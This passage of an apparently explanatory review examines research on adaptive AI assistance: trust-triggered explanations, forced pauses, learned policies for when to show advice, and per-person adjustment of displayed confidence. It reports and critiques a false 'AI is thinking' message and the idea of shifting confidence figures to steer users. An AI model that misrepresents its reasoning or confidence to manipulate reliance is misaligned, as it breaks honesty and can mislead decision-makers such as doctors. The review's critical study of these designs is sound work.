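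Pred-RC's target, matching how often a person uses the AI to the AI's chance of success, is also questionable. Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of success. A person who uses it 70% of the time, with no further clue to when it will succeed, makes the right choice in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of cases. Someone who always uses it makes the right choice in 70% of cases. But Pred-RC would withhold a cue that moved the person from 70% use to constant use, because the gap between use and chance of success would grow from zero to 30 points. This probably mattered little in the experiment, where most of the AI's chances were close to 0% or 100%. It would matter more for an AI whose chances are often nearer the middle.

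Fukuchi and Yamada also acknowledge that Pred-RC does not account for the person's own ability, even though people were right on only 84.4% of the images they chose to do themselves.

### Explanations matched to reported trust

Srinivasan and Thomason based their cues on the trust rating people gave after each case. In five experiments, they tested whether showing cues only when trust was very low or very high would improve decisions. Each condition had 30 people answering science questions or 20 doctors diagnosing patients. Some science participants had a calibrated AI, while others had an overconfident one that was right only 64% of the time.

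In the first experiment, an explanation supporting the AI's answer appeared when trust was below 5 out of 10. In the second, a counter-explanation appeared when trust was above 8. It kept the AI's answer but gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. For a diagnosis of acute laryngitis, for example, one reason was that pain around the right tonsil might suggest tonsillitis or pharyngitis.

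Besides accuracy, Srinivasan and Thomason measured "total inappropriate reliance", the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates. This sum can exceed 100% because each rate has its own denominator. The table gives the range of changes across the three versions of each experiment, counting only disagreements with the AI at the relevant level of trust.

| Cue | Trust | Target error | Total inappropriate reliance | Accuracy |
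|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | Below 5 | Under-reliance fell 13–31% | Fell 9–38% | Rose 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation | Above 8 | Over-reliance fell 10–23% | Fell 19–36% | Rose 8–20% |

All of the improvements from counter-explanations were significant, as were most of those from supporting explanations. Supporting explanations helped most with the overconfident version of the AI, where moments of low trust were also most common.

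The comparison has a weakness, because a cue can change which decisions count as low-trust or high-trust. If an explanation restores someone's trust, that person's later decisions leave the low-trust comparison, while those of people who stayed distrustful remain. The groups being compared may then contain different kinds of people, even though Srinivasan and Thomason assigned everyone at random. Counting every disagreement, whatever the person's trust, avoids most of this problem. On this count the adaptive groups still did better in almost every case, but Srinivasan and Thomason did not test those differences for significance, reasoning that the display was identical in both groups whenever trust was not extreme.

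The explanations also did not reflect how the AI reached its answers. The simulated AI chose them partly by chance, and Srinivasan and Thomason had GPT-4o write a convincing explanation for every possible answer, even ones it would not have chosen itself. A distrustful doctor who received a wrong diagnosis therefore saw a persuasive argument for it. Total inappropriate reliance still fell, which suggests that the doctors did not accept everything they read. The result shows how people respond to plausible arguments, but the study did not test whether an AI's real reasoning would help them.

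Extra time may also explain some of the benefit. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer, and no low-trust group had the same wait without the explanation.

The third experiment combined the two cues, giving people a supporting explanation when their trust was low and a counter-explanation when it was high. Srinivasan and Thomason tested the combination with a calibrated AI on the science questions and the diagnoses. In both tasks, it led to higher accuracy and less total inappropriate reliance than either cue alone or no cue. Each cue worked about as well in the combination as it had by itself.

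### Forced pauses and the "AI is thinking" message

In the fourth experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason tested delays that gave people no new information about the question. All participants answered science questions with a calibrated AI. When trust was above 8, they saw the AI's answer and had to wait ten seconds before making their final decision. When trust was below 5, they saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the answer appeared.

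The forced pause reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. Counter-explanations take time to read, so part of their benefit may also come from slowing users down. A designer could therefore use a pause to help overly trusting users without generating arguments against the AI's answer, which might contain mistakes.

The "AI is thinking" message was false, because the AI did no extra reasoning during the ten seconds. Srinivasan and Thomason hoped people would trust the answer more if they believed the AI had thought harder. But the message had little effect on inappropriate reliance, even when trust was low, and did not improve accuracy.

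Thirty people are too few to rule out a small benefit. The two delays also differed both in honesty and in what people could consider while they waited. The forced pause gave people time to consider an answer they could see, while the message made them wait with nothing new to consider. A system that really used the time to reason might have produced a better answer, but the experiment did not test this.

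The message also misrepresented what the AI was doing, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's ethical guidance against manipulating users by misrepresenting the AI's beliefs. This raises the broader question of how selective or misleading a tailored display may be.

### Adaptive cues with a language model

The fifth experiment replaced the simulated AI with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. The model answered each science question ten times and wrote out its reasoning each time. Its most common answer became the advice, and the share of attempts that gave this answer became the confidence figure.

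People with low trust saw the reasoning from one of the attempts that supported the advice, while people with high trust saw the reasoning from an attempt that reached the other answer, if there was one. These explanations came from the model's own attempts at the question, whereas GPT-4o had written those for the simulated AI.

| Measure | Trust | No cues | Adaptive cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |
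| Total inappropriate reliance | Below 5 or above 8 | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Under-reliance | Below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance | Above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |

The improvements are large, but people still made many mistakes. With adaptive cues, distrustful people rejected 44.4% of the right advice, and very trusting people accepted 42.4% of the wrong advice. The experiment had 30 people in each condition, and Srinivasan and Thomason report no significance tests for it. No group saw explanations all the time, so the improvement might have come from the explanations themselves rather than from matching them to trust.

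When the model gives the same answer in all ten attempts, the method has no opposing reasoning to show, so even a very trusting person sees no counter-explanation. This is sensible if the model is right, but it leaves people without help on the mistakes the model makes most confidently.

### Adaptive cues compared with constant ones

Srinivasan and Thomason's first two experiments compared adaptive explanations with explanations that were always visible. Constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate than no explanations. On science questions with a calibrated AI, constant supporting explanations increased under-reliance among people with low trust. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw an explanation every time saw many misleading ones and stopped believing them.

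Constant counter-explanations also helped less than adaptive ones. With the overconfident AI, very trusting people did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they never saw them. People may have stopped reading them closely.

Constant supporting explanations can also make people trust the AI too much. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, cites research in which people took any explanation as a sign that the AI was competent, whatever the explanation contained. It recommends having people actively check the advice, for example by asking them why it might be wrong. The results with supporting explanations partly fit this account. In two of the three versions, constant explanations reduced inappropriate reliance when trust was low but not across all decisions, which Srinivasan and Thomason take as a sign of over-reliance at other times.

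The results favor adaptive explanations but don't show why. People in the adaptive groups saw fewer explanations and saw them at particular moments. If frequent explanations are tiring or misleading, showing the same number of explanations at random moments might have worked just as well, but Srinivasan and Thomason had no group that tested this.

Fukuchi and Yamada compared showing cues at chosen times with showing them at random times, and chosen times worked better when cues were rare. However, the random-timing group was not part of the same randomized experiment, which weakens the comparison. Their cue was also a confidence rate, so the result may not carry over to explanations.

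The displays in Okamura and Yamada's comparison differed in both timing and content. The constant indicator showed the drone's reliability, whereas the text balloon contained a message telling people to doubt their choice. Timing made little difference when the message was a triangle or a cartoon, since neither produced significantly more manual inspections than the indicator alone. A fair test of timing would need a group that saw the same balloon throughout the storm.

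Warmsley and colleagues note that monitoring constant information can increase a person's workload, so showing fewer cues may be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve people's decisions.

### When high trust is deserved

Srinivasan and Thomason's rules used the trust that participants reported. A workplace system would usually have to infer trust, and the inference methods they tested worked poorly. Their participants also learned the correct answer each time. A doctor without that feedback may hold a mistaken view of the AI for much longer, and the experiments do not show whether the same cues would work in that situation.

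The participants were also online recruits from Britain and the United States who earned ten cents for each correct final decision. A doctor treating real patients has more reason to be careful but may have less time to read explanations or sit through pauses.

The rule for counter-explanations also treats high trust as a problem even when the AI deserves it. In the experiments with a simulated AI, it was right at most 71% of the time, so a trust rating of 9 or 10 was probably too generous, but the same rule could do harm with a much better AI.

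If an AI is right 95% of the time and a doctor 70% of the time, with two possible diagnoses and independent errors, the AI will be right in about 89 of every 100 disagreements. Suppose counter-explanations lower the doctor's acceptance of wrong advice by 10 percentage points and of right advice by 5. In those 100 cases, the doctor avoids about one mistake but makes four or five new ones. Total inappropriate reliance still falls by five points, because it gives equal weight to the rates of accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, however often each kind of advice occurs. A designer who looked only at that measure would conclude that the counter-explanations had worked.

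One of the two errors can also matter more than the other. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company selling a diagnostic assistant may worry more about over-reliance because it could be liable for the harm. They suggest a utility function that weights each error separately, which a system could use to learn when to show a cue.

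## Learned policies that choose the assistance for each person

Okamura and Yamada, like Srinivasan and Thomason, fixed in advance when a warning or an explanation would appear. Designers can instead have a system learn from records of past decisions which form of help gives the best results for which person. Researchers call the resulting rule a policy and describe it with three terms:

- The state is what the system knows before it acts, such as whether the person tends to over-rely, what kind of question they face and how uncertain the AI is.
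- The action is the form of help. The system might show its advice first, show it only after the person has given an initial answer, give an explanation without a recommendation, or offer no advice.
- The reward is a score for the outcome, such as 1 if the person's final decision is right and 0 if it is wrong.

A policy assigns an action, here a form of help, to every state. To learn one, researchers usually show people different forms of help at random, record the rewards, and find the action with the highest average reward in each state.

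A contextual bandit chooses assistance for each decision separately, while reinforcement learning also counts later effects. Suppose immediate advice gives a doctor an 80% chance of diagnosing today's patient correctly but teaches her little, so she has a 60% chance with a similar patient tomorrow. An explanation without a recommendation gives her a 70% chance today and an 80% chance tomorrow. A bandit would choose the immediate advice. Reinforcement learning multiplies tomorrow's reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, and adds it to today's. With γ = 0.99, the total is 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 1.39 for immediate advice and 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 1.49 for the explanation, so the system would choose the explanation. With γ = 0, it would make the same choice as the bandit.

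### A policy with eight states

Swaroop and colleagues used a bandit policy for their alien-medicine task. The policy had eight possible states, defined by whether the person was an over-relier, whether the AI was certain, and whether the question was easy.

| AI | Question | Over-relier | Not an over-relier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Easy | Advice first | Advice after an initial answer |
| Certain | Hard | Advice first | Advice first |
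| Uncertain | Easy | No advice | Advice first |
| Uncertain | Hard | No advice | Advice first |

The researchers derived the policy from records from their 2024 study. In each state, they chose the form of help that had led to significantly higher accuracy. If two forms had led to about the same accuracy, they chose the quicker one.

Where the records showed no clearly best option, they simulated the alternatives. For each past participant, they drew questions at random, looked up which help a candidate policy would give, and drew one of that participant's actual scores with that help in that state. They then kept the candidate with the highest average score. This technique, off-policy evaluation, compares policies without trying them on anyone. It assumes that people would have scored the same if they had seen a different mix of help beforehand.

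### Testing the policy on 526 people

In their second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues gave everyone a random mix of help until they had answered two probe questions. They used the probes to label each person, then switched each person to one of four policies. Each question was scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for the second-best and 0 for a wrong one, and the AI averaged about 0.70. The table shows how far people scored above or below the AI after the switch.

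| Policy | Over-reliers | Not over-reliers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the person's group | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| The other group's policy | −0.03 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Advice always first | −0.03 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| Random mix | −0.10 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

Over-reliers did significantly better with the tailored policy than with any alternative (p = 0.006 or lower for each). Participants who did not over-rely scored slightly lower with it, but the differences between policies could easily be due to chance. Across all participants, tailoring made no significant difference (p = 0.11).

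Tailoring also slowed down people who did not over-rely on the AI. They took about 51 seconds per question with the policy meant for them, 44 when advice always came first, and 40 with the policy meant for over-reliers.

The system may not have needed to sort people at all. Under the over-reliers' policy, over-reliers scored +0.03 and not-over-reliers scored +0.08. The test statistics imply that the analysis covered 226 over-reliers and 272 others, so giving everyone that policy would have averaged about +0.06, compared with +0.04 for tailoring, and taken about 37 seconds per question instead of 42. The gap in accuracy is too small to show that the common policy is better, but there is no sign that treating the two groups differently improved the overall result. The benefit to over-reliers seems to come from hiding advice when the AI is uncertain, and the others did well under that rule too.

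### An AI that is uncertain only when it is wrong

Hiding uncertain advice worked unusually well in this experiment because Swaroop and colleagues treated the AI as uncertain whenever it recommended a wrong medicine, and as certain whenever it recommended the best or second-best one. The policy for over-reliers therefore hid every wrong recommendation and no others.

Over-reliers could have done better with that much help. Copying every recommendation they still saw would have earned them 0.70 points per question on average, as much as the AI's whole score. If they had also solved half of the remaining questions alone, they would have finished 0.10 above the AI. They finished only 0.03 above it, so they must have solved few of the questions that came without a recommendation or rejected good recommendations on others.

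A real AI cannot hide only its mistakes. If a calibrated AI chose between two possible diagnoses for each of 100 patients, and was 95% confident about 60 of them and 60% confident about the other 40, it would misdiagnose three patients in the first group and 16 in the second. Suppose two doctors copy any advice they see. Without advice, one diagnoses 70% of the cases correctly and the other 55%.

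| What the doctor sees | Right diagnoses, 70% doctor | Right diagnoses, 55% doctor |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | 81 | 81 |
| Only advice given with 95% confidence | 85 | 79 |
| Only advice that is right | 94 | 91 |

The last row corresponds to the policy in the experiment. The middle row shows what a real system could do. It helps the stronger doctor only a little and harms the weaker one. To hide the 16 wrong diagnoses, the system must also hide 24 right ones. Hiding them all helps only if the doctor diagnoses more than 60% of those patients correctly.

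Many of the cases that are hard for an AI are probably hard for people too, which would make hiding advice even less useful. The alien task avoided this problem because the AI's chance of error was the same on easy and hard questions. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model may estimate its uncertainty poorly, but even perfect calibration would not satisfy their assumption.

### Comparing the person's chance of being right with the AI's

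Whether to hide uncertain advice depends on whether the person would do better alone. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates the person's chance of being right on each case. According to *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Ma and colleagues fitted a decision tree to users' earlier decisions and used it to decide when to show the AI's advice. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of simple questions. For a doctor, it might separate chest complaints, where she is right 80% of the time, from skin complaints, where she is right 55% of the time. If the AI is 65% confident, the system could then show its advice on the skin cases and hide it on the chest cases.

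This method accounts for ability, which Swaroop and colleagues' policy does not. But an estimate of ability does not indicate how a person responds to advice, so two doctors who are right equally often will get the same display even if one follows all of the AI's advice and the other ignores it.

### Policies for accuracy and for learning

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, aimed to improve people's skills as well as their immediate decisions. The goals are related because a person who never learns a task is unlikely to notice when the AI's advice is wrong.

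The participants chose exercise programs for fictional people. Daniel, for example, was an obese 31-year-old cook who wanted to become more flexible and lose weight. Participants had to decide whether pilates, tai chi and yoga would suit him better than running, dancing and rope skipping. A kinesiology expert had determined the right answers. Each answer depended on one of four concepts: the person's goal, the intensity they could manage, a medical condition, or safety.

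The state had five parts:

- the participant's need for cognition, high or low, based on four survey questions
- the concept behind the current question
- the AI's uncertainty
- the participant's accuracy so far on that concept, above or below 60%
- their accuracy on three unaided questions at the start, above or below 50%

Four concepts and two values for every other variable gave 64 states. The system could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both on request.

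To collect data, Buçinca and colleagues gave 142 people varying forms of help on 24 questions each, with unaided test questions before, between and after. They then applied Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. For each recorded decision, it adjusts the estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

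Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next state, and α controls how far each record moves the estimate. The term with "max" is the value of the best action in the next state. The reward combined two outcomes:

*r* = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*,

where *p* is 1 if the person answered the current question correctly, and *d* is 1 if they later answered an unaided test question on the same concept correctly. Because the method worked from finished records, it could credit each form of help with test results that came later.

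Buçinca and colleagues set λ to 1 and γ to 0.99 for the learning policies, and both to 0 for the accuracy policies. With both at 0, the formula leaves out the next state and only estimates how accurate people are with each form of help, as a contextual bandit would. The accuracy policies therefore didn't account for how help changes a person's later behavior, which is the same limitation of bandits that the researchers cite in arguing for reinforcement learning.

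The data were also sparse. The 142 people made 3,408 decisions with varying help, an average of about 13 for each of the 256 combinations of state and action. Combinations with the "no help" action had fewer because the researchers used it less often. Some of the policies' choices may therefore reflect chance.

The researchers tested the policies in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. Participants received either a policy matched to their need for cognition or one of several comparison displays. Each comparison display always showed a recommendation with an explanation, always showed an explanation alone, or varied the help at random.

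In both experiments, people with the accuracy policies made significantly more accurate decisions than people with the learning policies or any of the comparison displays. Harvard's engineering school reported in a news article on the published version that, in many cases, the person and the AI together outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

The learning policies did less well, leading to significantly more learning than the accuracy policies only among people with low need for cognition in the first experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the system had too few forms of help to choose from. The researchers knew of only one form that promoted learning, an explanation without a recommendation, and only one study had validated it.

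When the policies offered advice at the press of a button, people with high need for cognition requested it more than twice as often as people with low need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues had included the button because it might make people think harder, but it can't do much for people who rarely press it. Need for cognition did not reliably predict over-reliance in Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, but it may still help predict which forms of help a person will use.

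The accuracy result has the same weakness as Swaroop and colleagues' experiment. The uncertainty variable in the manuscript records whether the AI's recommendation was right, although Harvard SEAS describes the system as taking account of how confident the AI is. The policies could therefore learn to give a recommendation when it was right and something else when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on 28.6% of the questions in the evaluation experiments, so this information was very useful. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the simplification is unrealistic and say they made it to limit confounding factors.

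The experiments show that adaptive help can beat constant help when the system knows which advice is wrong. But none of the comparison displays used the AI's correctness while ignoring the person, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from adapting to the person's need for cognition and skill.

### Learning a separate policy for each person

Swaroop's and Buçinca's groups learned their policies from earlier participants and then sorted new users into categories. Bhatt and colleagues built Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about a user and learns a policy for that person alone as they work.

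Modiste is a contextual bandit that estimates how likely a person is to get a given question wrong with each form of help. Every estimate starts at 50%. After each decision, Modiste records the question, the help and whether the person was right. The more successful of its two versions estimates the error rate on a new question from the most similar questions the person has already answered. If a doctor was wrong on one of five similar cases with the AI's advice and on three of five without it, the estimates are 20% and 60%. Modiste then chooses the form of help with the lowest estimate, after an adjustment that favors forms it has rarely tried.

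Modiste can choose assistance without identifying why a person does badly with a particular kind of help. A doctor might make mistakes with the AI's advice because she copies its errors or because she wastes time disputing it. In either case, Modiste would learn to withhold the advice for similar patients.

Bhatt and colleagues first tested Modiste on simulated users based on the results of 20 real people. They compared it with showing everyone the same help and with a common policy, which followed the majority vote of policies learned for ten people. Modiste was significantly better only for users who needed different help on different questions. On general-knowledge questions, for example, these users made 5 percentage points more errors with Modiste than with the best possible choice of help, compared with 12 points more with the common policy or an AI that always gave advice. Modiste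 had nothing to improve when all forms of help worked equally well for a user, and the differences were not statistically significant when one form was always best.

Eighty new participants then used the tool or one of the alternatives. Thirty of them labeled 100 pictures of animals. They could get no help, a model's prediction, or a summary of how other people had labeled the picture. The researchers had corrupted some of the images so that the model would be more reliable for deer and cats, and the other people's labels more reliable for horses and frogs. People using the better version of Modiste made significantly fewer errors over the last ten pictures than every other group, including the one with the common policy (p < 0.001 for each comparison).

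That result supports learning during use, but each group had only five people, so the last ten pictures gave only 50 decisions per group. The researchers had also designed the pictures to require different kinds of help. A shared policy trained on more people might have learned the same pattern, since the model was better on deer and cats for everyone.

The other 50 participants answered 60 questions on biology, computer science, American foreign policy and elementary mathematics, with or without answers from text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI language model. Their differences in expertise were real, with some knowing more about mathematics and others more about biology. People using Modiste did better than people without help (p < 0.01), but no better than people who always saw the model's answers. Most participants were better off with the model whatever the topic, which left little to personalize.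 The main exception was mathematics, where the model was weak. Modiste often learned to hide the model's answers there, especially from people who were good at mathematics. With a stronger model, fewer people would gain from having answers hidden.

Learning from one person also takes time. With 60 questions, four topics and two forms of help, Modiste has an average of seven or eight decisions to learn from for each combination. It needs feedback after every decision on whether the person was right, and the participants also saw the correct result each time. Bhatt and colleagues note that the method would need to be extended for work where feedback is delayed.

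### When a person's trust changes

Srinivasan and Thomason's objection, that a person's response to a kind of help can change over time, also applies to learned policies. Suppose a doctor accepts two planted errors, and the system labels her an over-relier. Over the following weeks, she sees the AI make several mistakes and starts rejecting most of its advice. She now needs encouragement to accept good advice, but the system still treats her as an over-relier. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, the label never changed after the second probe.

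The other methods only partly handle the problem. Buçinca and colleagues' system updates its record of the person's accuracy on each concept, but this record measures skill rather than trust. Modiste keeps learning, but it stores all the person's earlier decisions and picks out the most similar ones, however old. If the doctor's behavior changes after 50 patients, those 50 decisions will still affect its estimates.

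Reinforcement learning could in principle handle changing trust, because it can represent how assistance given now affects later states. But trust would have to be part of the state, and the methods Srinivasan and Thomason tested for inferring trust missed many moments of high and low trust. Adding trust to the state would also require much more data. If Buçinca and colleagues had divided trust into low, medium and high, their 64 states would have become 192, and the average number of decisions for each combination of state and action would have fallen from 13 to about four.

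Swaroop and colleagues found signs that the help people saw early on changed how they used the AI later. They suggest that full reinforcement learning could account for this, but warn that such a model would be more complex and hard to learn from noisy human behavior.

### What each method has to know

| Method | Knowledge about the person | Source of that knowledge | Right answers needed during use |
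|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | Over-relier or not | Two probe questions | For the probes |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Need for cognition, initial skill, current skill on each concept | Survey, unaided test, running record | For every question that updates the record |
| Bhatt and colleagues | Error rate with each form of help on similar questions | The person's own decisions during use | After every decision |
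| Ma and colleagues | Chance of being right on each case | Decisions collected beforehand | Not once the estimate exists |

Modiste would learn very slowly in a hospital where the true diagnosis emerges weeks later. Two probes on closed cases would be more practical, but the hospital would still need a good estimate of the AI's uncertainty and a way to tell easy patients from hard ones, both of which Swaroop and colleagues' experiment provided.

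Policies also differ in how they treat people who reject good advice. Swaroop and colleagues' policy would group someone who ignores the AI with the careful users and keep showing them advice, usually before they answer. Such a person does equally well with and without advice, so Modiste would not favor showing it. Neither policy would learn to make the person more receptive, because the reward depends on accuracy with the available forms of help, and none of these addresses the person's reluctance. To correct under-reliance, a designer would have to add an action that does, such as a supporting explanation or a higher displayed confidence. The experiments by Swaroop, Buçinca and Bhatt's groups changed only the assistance and never altered a confidence figure.

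## Changing the confidence number itself for each person

Changing the displayed confidence would directly address a person's tendency to trust the AI too little or too much, which the learned policies left unchanged. A trusting doctor and a distrustful one would see different figures for the same diagnosis, so that both would judge it equally likely to be right. To choose those figures, the system needs a model of how each doctor interprets a percentage.

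### Working backward from a person's reading

The calculation uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p*, written logit(*p*), is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). It is negative below 50%, 0 at 50%, about 0.85 at 70% and about 2.2 at 90%. The sigmoid function turns log-odds back into a probability.

*Learning to Trust* describes a person's reading of a displayed figure *d* as

perceived log-odds = *b* + *s* × logit(*d*),

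where *b* is baseline trust and *s* is confidence sensitivity. Someone with *b* = 0 and *s* = 1 takes every figure at face value. The paper uses the equation to explain how people learn about an AI, but a designer could also solve it for the figure that makes a person perceive the model confidence *p*:

*d* = sigmoid((logit(*p*) − *b*) / *s*).

Suppose two doctors both have *s* = 1, but the trusting one has *b* = +0.8 and the distrustful one has *b* = −0.8. An accurate figure of 70% looks like 84% to the trusting doctor and 51% to the distrustful one. The formula shows the trusting doctor 51% and the distrustful one 84%, so both perceive 70%.

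Now suppose each doctor follows advice only when it seems more than 60% likely to be right. This threshold is plausible. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), participants seemed to trust an AI less when shown a confidence figure below 60% than when shown no figure, and they trusted it significantly more when the figure was above 80%.

With accurate figures, the trusting doctor accepts all the advice, because even 50% looks like 69% to her. The distrustful doctor accepts advice only when the model's confidence is above 77%. With figures adjusted for each doctor, both accept advice whenever the model's confidence is above 60%.

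| Model confidence | Trusting doctor sees | Distrustful doctor sees | Effect on trusting doctor | Effect on distrustful doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35% | 73% | Now rejects | Still rejects |
| 65% | 45% | 81% | Still accepts | Now accepts |
| 70% | 51% | 84% | Still accepts | Now accepts |
| 80% | 64% | 90% | Still accepts | Still accepts |

The adjustment cannot help either doctor tell right advice from wrong advice at the same level of model confidence. If the model makes 100 diagnoses at 70% confidence, the distrustful doctor, who used to reject them all, now accepts them all, including the 30 wrong ones. This improves her accuracy only if she would have been right on fewer than 70 by herself.

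### Where the formula breaks down

If there are only two possible diagnoses, the 35% shown in the first row of the table contradicts the AI's recommendation, because it implies a 65% chance that the other diagnosis is correct. For the trusting doctor, this happens whenever the model's confidence is below 69%.

A designer could refuse to show anything below 50%, but then the adjustment would change none of the trusting doctor's decisions. The only advice she should start rejecting has a model confidence between 50% and 60%, and the formula gets her to reject it by displaying figures between 31% and 40%. If the display showed 50% instead, she would perceive it as 69% and still accept the advice.

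The same limit applies to anyone whose baseline trust *b* is above about 0.41, whatever their confidence sensitivity. The log-odds of 50% is zero, so these people perceive a displayed 50% as sigmoid(*b*), which is above 60%. Changing the number therefore works better for correcting under-reliance than over-reliance, at least when there are two options. With five possible diagnoses, the AI's first choice could have a confidence of 35% without contradiction.

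Many people may be above that limit. In *Learning to Trust*, 200 participants judged whether an AI had correctly identified the more common color in a display of moving dots. Their estimated baseline trust at the start averaged 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.56, so a typical participant read 50% as about 65%. If baseline trust follows a normal distribution, nearly two-thirds of them started above 0.41. But they knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, and people using a familiar medical system might start with a different level of trust.

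Low confidence sensitivity causes a different failure, because the formula divides by *s*. For someone with *b* = 0 and *s* = 0.1, the system would have to show 88% to convey 55%, and more than 99.9% to convey 70%. If *s* is zero, the displayed figure has no effect. If *s* is negative, the person takes high confidence as a bad sign, and the formula produces low figures when the AI's confidence is high.

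The starting estimates of sensitivity in *Learning to Trust* averaged 0.69 with a standard deviation of 1.8. If sensitivity were normally distributed with those values, about a third of people would fall below zero. Some of that spread probably reflects the difficulty of inferring a person's first impressions from a short record, but the formula would also have to work from a short record.

### How differently people read confidence

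Research outside AI supports the equation's use of a straight line in log-odds. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) used the same form to describe how people estimate probabilities from charts, and allowed for differences between participants. In *Learning to Trust*, a version of the equation that updated after each trial matched 75% of people's judgments, compared with 50% for guessing.

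Other evidence suggests that people disagree about what a confidence figure measures, and two parameters cannot capture that disagreement. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some read a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer. Several switched between interpretations during the interview, so even a good estimate of one person's *b* and *s* might hold for only part of a conversation.

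The same researchers ran an experiment in which 5,151 people rated answers shown with confidence labels, percentages, sources or no indicator. The indicators slightly changed how people perceived the chatbot, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. If percentages influence perceptions so little, altering them may have less effect than the formula predicts.

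Replacing numbers with words doesn't remove the differences. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people meant very different things by "very confident". In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) point out that even researchers have disagreed about whether 75% is high or medium confidence.

In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked laypeople to look for skin cancer in 15 images with help from an AI that was right about 12 of them. When participants disagreed with the AI, they differed greatly in how likely they were to switch to its answer. Those who said they were familiar with probability and statistics appeared more likely to switch, although this analysis was exploratory.

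Cao and colleagues found no significant benefit from replacing the AI's raw percentages with calibrated ones, but presenting the calibrated confidence as a frequency, such as "correct in nine out of ten similar cases", helped people adjust their reliance. A frequency is accurate and the system can show it to everyone, so a designer would have reason to try it before altering the confidence number for individual users.

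### Estimating the two parameters for one person

Small errors in the estimate can reverse a decision. Suppose the system believes a doctor's baseline trust is 0.8 when it is really 0.3. It shows her 51% for a diagnosis with 70% model confidence, and she reads this as 59%. She rejects advice she would have accepted if the system had shown the accurate figure.

*Learning to Trust* assumes that a person who perceives a 70% chance that the AI is correct will call it correct 70% of the time. On this assumption, the system would need about 75 judgments to estimate *b* to within ±0.5 with 95% confidence, even if *s* were already known. An error of 0.5 is slightly smaller than the standard deviation of *b* between participants in that paper.

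The people who most need correction may also be the hardest to measure. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a pilot study, fitted a separate curve to each participant's choices at different levels of risk. Two participants chose the same option in every trial, and the researchers could not reliably estimate their parameters. Similarly, the choices of a doctor who accepts everything show that her baseline trust is above some level, but not how far above, and they give no information about her sensitivity.

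The system also cannot tell from a person's choices alone how they read the figure and what standard they apply to it. The distrustful doctor in the example accepts advice only when the model confidence is above 77%. A doctor who reads every figure correctly but has a threshold of 77% would behave the same way. She may have chosen that threshold because she is right 77% of the time on her own. Showing her 84% when the model confidence was 70% would give her a false belief and lead her to accept advice less reliable than her own judgment.

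*Learning to Trust* mostly avoids this problem because participants judged whether the AI was right and earned a cent for each correct judgment. They had no competing answer of their own, since the two colors had equal numbers of dots. A system for doctors would need to ask similarly direct questions or estimate each doctor's ability independently.

### What an inaccurate figure does to reliance

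Fregosi and colleagues tested what happens when stated confidence is wrong. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After a first attempt, participants saw an AI's answer labeled with high, medium or low confidence and could then change their own answer. The AI was a script that answered ten of the 20 puzzles correctly.

The researchers called the label calibrated when it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, and miscalibrated in the opposite cases. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated labels but only 2 on those with miscalibrated ones.

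They also calculated an index for each type of error, where higher values are worse. The automation bias index compares the odds of accepting wrong advice with the odds of rejecting it, and the conservatism bias index compares the odds of rejecting right advice with the odds of accepting it.

| Confidence label | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
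| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

People accepted wrong advice less often when the confidence label was low than when it was high, but they also rejected correct advice far more often. Showing a trusting doctor a lower number could have both effects. It would improve her decisions only if most of the advice she stopped accepting was worse than her own judgment.

The 20-point gain probably overstates the value of ordinary calibration, because the calibrated labels marked which answers were right, much as the AI's uncertainty did in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment. All participants also saw the same advice and label on each puzzle, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result.

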